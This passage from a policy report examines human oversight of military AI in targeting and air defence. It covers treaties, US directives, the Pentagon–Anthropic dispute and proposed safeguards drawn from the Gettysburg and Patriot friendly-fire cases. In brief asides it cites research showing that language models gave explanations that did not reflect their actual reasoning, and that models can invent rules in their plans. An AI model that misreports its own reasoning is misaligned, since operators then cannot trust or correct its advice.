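The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy began as a US initiative, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. The State Department's description of it includes decision support and the fusion of intelligence data, so it covers the software that Directive 3000.09 may miss. According to Kahn and colleagues, under provision G states "should ensure" that personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, have enough training to make informed judgements in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.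 The word "should" leaves each state to decide how much training is enough.

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The group's provisional text of May 2025 calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This goes further than provision G in one way, because a navy can't detect automation bias through training alone and would have to measure how often its operators accept wrong advice. But the text covers only lethal autonomous weapons, where the operator may have no advice to accept or reject. It leaves out decision support, where automation bias is a more direct danger. The group decides by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the UN effort had still not met its main goals, partly because countries disagree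 about how to define lethal autonomous weapons.

The REAIM summits on responsible military AI have lost support from the largest powers. The United States endorsed the documents from the first two, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

JSP 936 and the NATO principles apply more directly to forces that operate together. JSP 936 is an internal British directive, so Ministry of Defence staff must follow it, but it gives a civilian harmed by a strike no new right to sue. It implements five British principles, one of which requires the relevant people to understand AI systems and their outputs. One of NATO's six principles, "bias mitigation", concerns unintended bias in AI applications and data, not an operator's tendency to defer to a machine.

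These differences could matter in a multinational force. If a British frigate receives a target recommendation from an American headquarters, its crew must understand the recommendation well enough to satisfy British policy, but they may not know which model produced it or how well that model performed in tests. No common standard specifies what the headquarters must send with the recommendation.

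### "Meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment"?

Many campaigners and some governments want the law to require "meaningful human control" over weapons, while the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither phrase has an agreed definition, so the two sides mostly disagree about what each would allow.

Supporters of meaningful human control argue that a person must be able to understand what a weapon will do and stop it if necessary. They distrust the word "appropriate" because the armed force using the weapon decides what is appropriate. If a navy can declare that one click is appropriate for approving a hundred targets in a crisis, it is hard to see what would violate the rule. Human Rights Watch wants both national law and a new treaty, because a department can rewrite or waive its own policy.

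The US government told a UN meeting in 2016 that its wording is deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. If a ship faces 20 missiles, a commander who activates an automatic defence in a cleared area may protect it better than an operator who has to approve each shot, with no more danger to civilians. The commander exercises judgement by deciding when, where and against what the system may fire, so a rule that required manual control of each shot could lead to deaths without improving any decision.

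A person can also control a weapon without exercising much judgement. In some of the Patriot incidents of 2003, a person approved the shot on a track that the computer had misidentified. That person could have refused, so on a narrow reading the weapon was under human control. In the Gettysburg case, by contrast, people with correct information judged the situation soundly, but none of them used the available veto in time. A useful standard would have to cover both the operator's power to stop an attack and the information and time the operator has to decide.

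When AI only supports decisions, a person always makes the final choice, so requirements for "meaningful" control and "appropriate" judgement are easy to satisfy on paper. An officer who approves 20 machine-written plans in a minute formally controls all 20, but whether that control is meaningful, or the judgement appropriate, depends on what the officer could realistically have checked.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

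US policy moved towards faster adoption of AI in 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that called for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". He also ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

The armed forces were already using Anthropic's Claude models when the company refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The department then took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, and a legal battle followed.

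The department argues that the law and the chain of command should set the limits on military operations. NSPM-11 states this principle broadly, saying that no company should be able to block, disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which US forces depend. A captain under missile attack can't negotiate with a supplier, and voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets agencies grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that observers largely consider this a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

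Anthropic's case is stronger on reliability, because a developer may know about faults that a customer has not found, and a use can be lawful but not yet safe. "Any lawful use" is also a broad permission, because US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Anthropic was therefore asking for a stricter limit than the department's public rules contain, so assurances that the department would obey the law could not resolve the disagreement.

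Neither of the disputed safeguards would have prevented people from using Claude to help choose targets. NOTUS says that Claude reportedly helped with the 1,000 strikes on the first day of the war with Iran. If a person approved each target, even after only a brief look, the strikes did not involve a fully autonomous weapon.

The person's role may shrink further. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of Western reporting, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine. It says that people initiate actions under current rules, but that the doctrine foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. If the summary is accurate, such a move would leave officers to stop bad attacks that the AI had initiated, an arrangement that resembles command by negation.

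NSPM-11 includes some safeguards. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct them, and orders a curriculum to teach staff about AI's limits. It also orders a governance policy for AI in national security systems generally, which could cover advisory tools that aren't part of a weapon. But the memorandum creates no rights that an outsider could enforce in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil-liberties group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's language on constitutional rights as "lip service".

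### What Congress has required and proposed

Existing law mainly requires the Pentagon to report to Congress. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires an annual report through 2029 listing the lethal autonomous weapons approved under Directive 3000.09 and those that received waivers, with dates. The next year's act extended these provisions to legal reviews, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a catalogue of AI laws. A headquarters tool that only recommends targets would not appear in these reports.

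The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much more in its June 2026 draft of the act for fiscal year 2027. Liang reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law and require commanders to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Investigators could use that record to establish whether an error came from old data, a model or a person's decision. The draft would also create a database of failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses.

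According to NOTUS, the draft also covers advisory software, because it would forbid the armed forces to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft does not specify how much time or information the person must have. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the coming revision but would welcome a law that made people central to decisions about using force. Senator Mike Rounds warned that any policy could be out of date within six months. Both points are reasons to put the basic duty in law and leave technical details to rules the department can update more easily.

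The House committee's version is shorter. It tells the department to consider many of the same issues when it revises the directive, but leaves it more of the choices. The Senate draft would also rely on the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, to establish that these systems work against realistic opponents, but the department's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress had not enacted a final bill by early December.

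## Which oversight arrangements would catch the known failures?

Law and policy require human judgement over the use of force, but mostly leave armed forces to work out how to provide it. Debates about how to do so usually focus on a person's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A system with a human in the loop acts only if a person approves. A system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. If the human is out of the loop, nobody can step in once the system is running. Patriot has a person in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. A missile that picks its own target after launch, with no radio link back to the ship, leaves people out of the loop.

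These labels describe who can press a button, but that person also needs time, information and authority to make a sensible decision. When Gettysburg fired at the Super Hornets, its captain had the authority to hold fire but lacked the right information. The strike group's legal officer had that information but could not order the ship to hold fire.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, define meaningful involvement as the ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's output, either at the moment of decision or earlier, through its design. They describe five levels of autonomy, each with different requirements for human involvement. Staff who receive machine advice should question its assumptions. People who supervise a machine need fixed points at which they must intervene or review, rather than just monitoring it passively. At the highest level, people can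 act only beforehand, through testing and doctrine. They argue that risk grows when people's engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. They offer no experiment, but the case of the Patriot crews who approved shots at misidentified aircraft fits their argument.

### What is left of 100 seconds

Suppose a ship's radar first detects an object 30 km away, closing at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in 100 seconds. The captain wants to intercept it at least 9 km out, to leave time for a second attempt, and the ship's interceptor averages 900 metres a second. With plausible figures for the other steps, the time goes as follows:

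| Time after detection | Distance of the object | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 s | 30–24 km | The radar confirms the track and the crew tries IFF |
| 20–50 s | 24–15 km | Time left for review |
| 50–60 s | 15–12 km | The captain gives the order and the crew launches |
| 60–70 s | 12–9 km | The interceptor flies out |
| 70–100 s | 9–0 km | Reserve for a second shot or a close-range gun |

Thirty seconds is enough to radio the object and wait for a reply, or to ask another ship what it sees, but probably not both. If the radar first detects the object at 20 km, the crew has no time for review, because it finishes the first step three seconds after the captain should have given the order. If a radar aircraft detects the object at 90 km and shares the data, the crew gains another 200 seconds. Better sensor coverage can therefore help human judgement as much as a rule about who approves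 the shot.

Twenty such objects arriving together would leave 1.5 seconds to review each. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare* proposes that people supervise the whole decision cycle from above, using their discretion over functions that machines carry out. That makes sense in a mass missile attack.

Planning usually leaves minutes or hours for people to check the machine's work. At the speeds recorded in DASH 3, a staff could spend nine minutes checking the machine's plan and still finish in about half the time people usually took. In a fast attack, however, people have to do most of the checking before the object appears.

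### Limits on where and when a system may be used

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recommends that commanders authorise a decision-support system only for particular times, places and circumstances, and withdraw permission when conditions change. It compares this to rules of engagement, which commanders already tighten or relax. A later version of the work, *AI for Military Decision Making* (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2025), adds that forces should be ready to adjust the software's settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change. For example, a captain might let a machine-learning detector label contacts in calm water but require an operator to confirm its labels in rough seas.

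Probasco and colleagues point to models of shopping, traffic and supply chains that began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. The radar detectors tested on the Chinese coast failed in a similar way when the sea changed. These cases show why a system needs limits, but they do not show that commanders would set good ones. Limits are especially hard to set for an all-purpose language model that can summarise a report, draft a plan and send orders to a drone from the same text box. Users will tend to try such models on tasks that nobody has tested, so Probasco and colleagues want to restrict them to a defined set.

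An enemy attack is likely to create unfamiliar conditions, so strict limits could take a tool away when the crew needs it most. A commander can reduce this risk by narrowing the tool's role instead of switching it off. The detector could still draw attention to a contact, for instance, but no longer label it hostile. A harder problem is that limits tend to loosen after a success, as the Army's limits on Patriot's automatic mode did after the Gulf War. Patriot's success against ballistic missiles was weak evidence of how it would treat a returning jet. Commanders should relax a limit only on evidence from conditions like the ones they expect.

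### Testing the whole force together

A ship, its software and its crew can each pass a separate test and still fail when they work together. Probasco and colleagues recommend certifying a unit's ability to carry out its commander's intent with a decision-support system, and repeating the assessment often, if not continuously. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, also wants armed forces to judge both the model's reliability and how well people and machines work as a team under uncertainty.

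The best evidence for joint training comes from failures where it was lacking. All three causes in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary of the Gettysburg shootdown concern training and teamwork. The cruiser and the carrier Truman spent nearly 60% of their time under way apart, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). On the same deployment, a jet was also lost when it fell from Truman's hangar bay during an evasive turn. The Navy found that poor communication between the bridge, flight deck control and hangar control contributed to that loss. These cases don't show how much joint training would have been enough.

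A short exercise will probably miss an intermittent fault. If IFF fails to match replies to tracks on one aircraft recovery in 20, an exercise with ten recoveries has a 40% chance of revealing the fault. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 60 recoveries. Testers can learn more per day at sea by creating the faults themselves. They could switch off one jet's transponder without telling the ship, or delay one unit's reports by four seconds, and see whether anyone notices.

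Such tests use ships, flying hours and people. SIGNAL Media reports that Vice Admiral McLane told a 2026 conference that the US surface fleet had about 6,500 unfilled posts at sea, or 42 per ship. He wants crews to be as full as possible when basic training starts, so that everyone who deploys has trained with the team. A Navy captain describing a laboratory's AI work told The Washington Times (2026) that the hard part is getting opportunities to try out fixes, which exercises provide.

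Operations will also keep pulling ships out of their groups, as happened to Gettysburg. Even if a full exercise is impossible each time a ship returns, the ship could run a brief check before taking over air defence. Within an hour, it could challenge several friendly aircraft whose positions it already knows, compare tracks with the carrier and confirm the plan for returning jets.

### Showing the condition of the evidence

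Much of the evidence behind a label disappears before it reaches the operator. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick says a destroyer's executive officer (XO), the second in command, should expect software to show which data led to its advice and how uncertain it is, and to fail "loudly enough that watch standers notice". Babick also wants crews to ask what a recommendation left out as well as what it used. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for Brazil's armed forces, would require every recommendation to include a justification traceable to the data sources.

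For an approaching aircraft, the display might read: "Hostile. Source: one unit's report, four minutes old. No IFF reply. IFF last confirmed working six hours ago. Link 16 down." An officer who read that would have reason to ask for other evidence. The wording matters too. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The longer version lets a reader ask how many past cases there were and whether they resemble the present one.

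An aviation case study by Kahn and colleagues found that the design of cockpit systems contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. They recommend keeping the design consistent and clearly warning existing users when it changes. But more explanation does not always help. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models' explanations did not reflect how the models had reached their answers, and other research in which explanations made people more willing to accept bad advice. Showing a time stamp or the name of a sensor is safer than showing a persuasive explanation, because a technician can check those details.

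Adding four indicators to each track would clutter the screen. CEC's 2001 stress test involved 800 to 1,000 tracks, which would mean at least 3,200 more items. The display could show these details only for a track that an operator selects or that the crew may soon engage. Alarms should also be limited, because Gettysburg's identification systems reportedly broke down 11 times a day, and a crew would soon learn to ignore a siren that sounded each time. A permanent status line that the outgoing watch must read to the incoming one would be harder to overlook at a change of shift.

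### Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's

An operator who sees the AI's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. *Automation Bias*, a page on a personal wiki, suggests having operators write down their own assessment before consulting the AI, but gives no experimental evidence that this helps.

In the earlier pairing of a 95% accurate classifier with an 80% accurate operator, the classifier will mislabel five of every 100 contacts. The operator will catch about four of those errors by judging each contact independently, and none by copying the classifier's labels. But an independent operator will disagree with the classifier on 23 contacts, and the classifier will usually be right. The crew needs a way to settle disagreements, such as another sensor, or it will spend a lot of effort overruling correct labels.

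The experiments so far do not show how much it matters whether people answer before or after seeing the machine's advice. The West Point cadets answered before receiving advice, while the radiologists in the mammogram study rated images with the suggestions in front of them. Wrong advice misled the radiologists much more, which is encouraging for answering first, but the people, tasks and advice also differed. A navy could test this cheaply by giving two groups of crews the same simulated contacts and hiding the machine's label from one group until its members had answered.

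Writing down a judgement might take ten of the 30 seconds available for review, so the method suits planning and distant contacts better than incoming missiles. Writing a judgement down could also make operators stick to a bad first guess, as the crew of Vincennes stuck to the F-14 label. Asking them to record what would change their minds, such as "climbing" or "civilian radio reply", might reduce that risk.

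### Independent checks before high-stakes acts

Annett and Giordano propose mandatory human checkpoints when an operation reaches defined escalation thresholds. The Brazilian design has a similar checkpoint. Several AI agents can gather and analyse information, but a person must approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect. Limiting checkpoints to these cases saves human attention for acts that are hard to reverse.

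Aegis ships already have one automatic check, the IFF challenge before a missile launch. But a missing reply lets the launch go ahead, even when the reply is missing because the ship's own IFF has failed. In the Station HYPO article, Eyer writes that ships in Gettysburg's situation were expected to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly".

A more useful check would rely on a different source. The carrier could compare the contact with its list of aircraft still in the air, or another ship could challenge the contact with its own equipment. The person checking should see the raw evidence before the first crew's label, or they may only repeat it. Some checks should also happen before a label leaves the ship, because an AI system's misclassification could spread across sensor networks before anyone had time to stop it (Small Wars Journal, 2025). A network could mark a hostile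 label as provisional until another source supports it.

Requiring extra approval can itself be dangerous, as it was when Patriot units lost their authority to fire in 2003. One compromise is to let the captain decide alone if the second source does not answer within ten seconds. This protects the ship but weakens the check when communications are poor, which is also when misidentification is most likely. Commanders can also require confirmation while friendly jets are returning and drop the requirement during a confirmed missile attack.

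### A cease-fire that anyone can call

The Navy responded to the silence and confusion around Gettysburg by calling for more "forceful backup". Under a stronger arrangement, anyone who believed that a ship was about to attack a friendly aircraft could call a cease-fire on that track. The ship would then have to hold fire for a fixed time unless its captain expressly overrode the call. On military firing ranges, anyone who sees a danger can similarly stop the shooting.

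The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire that night were ignored or unheard, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information. A cease-fire call that took effect within 30 seconds of the first engagement could have prevented the second.

Airlines faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when several crashes happened after junior crew members saw the danger but did not challenge the captain firmly enough. Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains junior staff to challenge their captains and captains to listen. Flying has since become much safer, but aircraft, navigation and warning systems improved over the same period, so the accident record can't show how much the training contributed.

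A mistaken call could also get people killed. During a 15-second pause, an object moving at 300 metres a second comes 4.5 km closer, and an enemy who got onto the radio circuit could try to use the call to stop the ship from defending itself. Encrypting the circuit and limiting the pause to one track would reduce both dangers. The call should also travel by more than one route, so that faulty software can't block it, as reportedly happened to one warning on Gettysburg. Using voice, a console button and a separate alarm would make it less likely that every route fails at once.

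### Practising without the system

Probasco and colleagues want operators to qualify through classroom study and practical experience, with examinations for those whose systems support lethal decisions. They cite a training programme at the US agency that analyses satellite images as an early model. Michael Brode's 2025 thesis on automated battle management, summarised in Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, recommends training both with and without automation so that operators learn when to override the system and how to manage if it fails.

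Babick writes that satellite navigation weakened sailors' ability to navigate by the stars within a generation, and that the Navy is still trying to recover the skill. He wants the executive officer to ask three questions before accepting an AI tool: what manual process exists if it fails, whether the crew can work without it, and whether important knowledge has moved from people into the software. He also insists that the tool run entirely on the ship's own computers. This makes sense at sea, but it also suits his own field, since he works for the company EdgeRunner and has a background in AI that runs on local hardware.

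Research on the lumberjack effect supports the diagnosis but does not show how often crews need to practise. An hour a month might be enough to maintain plotting skills but not the skills needed to manage a crowded air battle.

Practice also takes time that crews need for sleep. Babick notes that crews may alternate six hours on watch with six hours off for weeks. Captain Gerard Roncolato, in *Specialization vs. Warfighting*, suggests that immersive simulators could teach faster than the Navy's traditional instructor-led classes. But if a service uses AI to cut its staff, such as by replacing a manual cell of 2,000 with a team of 20, practice will not let the remaining people do all of the old work by hand. Such a team should instead practise choosing the few most important targets, verifying them and leaving the rest.

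### Logs and incident reports

The safeguards described so far work before or during a decision, while records help prevent later mistakes. Probasco and colleagues recommend routinely logging how people use a system and how well it performs, and reporting any harm. They also suggest publishing some reports, so that other armed forces can avoid the same error and rivals are less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. Commander Michael Posey argues in *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center* that the Navy should standardise data collection across its commands. Without common definitions, one fleet may record a "rejected recommendation" where another would record a "modified plan", and analysts can't combine the figures.

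Logs would record the number of times things went right, which accident inquiries lack. But if reviewers check 300 randomly chosen recommendations and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

US civil aviation offers a model for reporting mistakes. Pilots and controllers have been able to report theirs confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The US military also has formal procedures for reporting mishaps, but the public sees little of what is reported. The Naval Safety Command's public reading room lists no redacted safety investigation reports. After the Gettysburg shootdown, accounts by the aircrew appeared on social media. Investigators found that the crew were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat, according to Air Force Times. The admiral who oversaw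 the inquiry advised sending its report to dozens of Navy units and commands.

Commanders may worry that logs will reveal secrets or be used as evidence against them, in which case people may stop recording their doubts. Separating safety reports from disciplinary inquiries would help, and the Navy can share classified lessons internally without publishing them. Someone also has to analyse the data, and CIMSEC's *We are at Risk of Forgetting the Lessons of the 2017 Collisions*, an open letter to the head of the Navy, warns that the service is losing the human-performance experts it was supposed to place on the staffs that prepare its forces.

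### One officer who owns the combined risk

Faults that each look tolerable can be dangerous in combination. Suppose five safeguards protect a friendly jet from a missile, and each fails independently 10% of the time. All five will fail together once in 100,000 cases. If bad equipment and missed training raise the failure rate of three of them to 50%, that becomes once in 800 cases. The danger is 125 times greater even though every safeguard is still in place. A fault shared by several safeguards would increase it further.

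This is the total risk that Vice Admiral Wikoff admitted failing to assess before the Gettysburg shootdown. When several ships operate together, it can easily become no one's responsibility. In a letter to new commanding officers, Admiral Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, tells each of them they are "the single accountable officer for everything in your unit". A captain's unit is one ship, and the letter does not put the captain in charge of another ship's data link or the air wing's briefing.

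Probasco and colleagues propose an AI safety officer in each unit, who would advise operators and document incidents. CSET's 2025 report calls this person a responsible AI officer. On Gettysburg, however, such an officer might have done little about the broken IFF system or the missed exercise, because neither involved AI. An officer at strike-group level needs to be responsible for the combined risk, with a current list of faults and the power to act on it. That officer could delay a strike, route returning jets away from a ship with poor IFF or temporarily hand air defence to another ship.

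Roncolato, a retired captain who commanded a destroyer and later a destroyer squadron, gives a reason to doubt that one person can do this. He thinks the Gettysburg investigation assumed that the captain should have known more, and asks which piece of knowledge a captain could safely do without. No individual can master every system in a strike group. He proposes that officers concentrate on fighting the ship while senior enlisted technicians master its systems. But in a 2021 GAO survey that he cites, 69% of surface officers called the current generalist approach insufficient.

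A risk owner could work within Roncolato's division of labour. That person would need to know that an IFF interrogator was unreliable, which other safeguards depended on it and what the group planned to do that night, but not how to repair the interrogator. Giving the job to the admiral or a deputy would avoid creating another post that the Navy can't fill. Either would also have the authority to change the plan, which a junior safety officer would lack.

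### Matching the safeguards to the failures

Some of these arrangements deal with old-fashioned data links and others with learned models. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one kind of system may not apply to another, and the same is true of remedies. For example, limits based on training data would not have repaired Gettysburg's IFF, and a rejoining check with known aircraft would not reveal an invented rule in a language model's plan.

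In the table, "never tested" means no published trial has compared joint ship and aircraft operations with and without the safeguard. Classified trials may exist.

| Safeguard | Known failure it could catch | What it could miss | Test in a joint force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | A learned detector working in unfamiliar seas | A change that nobody notices | Never tested |
| Whole-force testing | IFF replies that don't match tracks, or incompatible software | Rare faults and new kinds of deception | CEC's sea trials tested the network, but not whether such testing reduces friendly fire |
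| Display of health, age, source and uncertainty | Old labels, single-source labels and unnoticed IFF faults | Errors that the system cannot detect | Never tested |
| Own judgement first | Automation bias | Bad data that mislead both person and machine | Never tested |
| Independent check | A wrong label or swapped track before a shot | An error that both sources share | Never tested, though Aegis has an automatic IFF check in service |
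| Cease-fire by anyone | Correct information that does not reach the firing ship | A mistake that everyone believes | Never tested |
| Practice without the system | Lost skills and sudden outages | A fault while the system seems to work | Never tested |
| Logs and incident reports | Repeated errors and near misses | The first occurrence | Never tested |
| One owner of combined risk | Several tolerable faults at once | A single sudden fault | Never tested |
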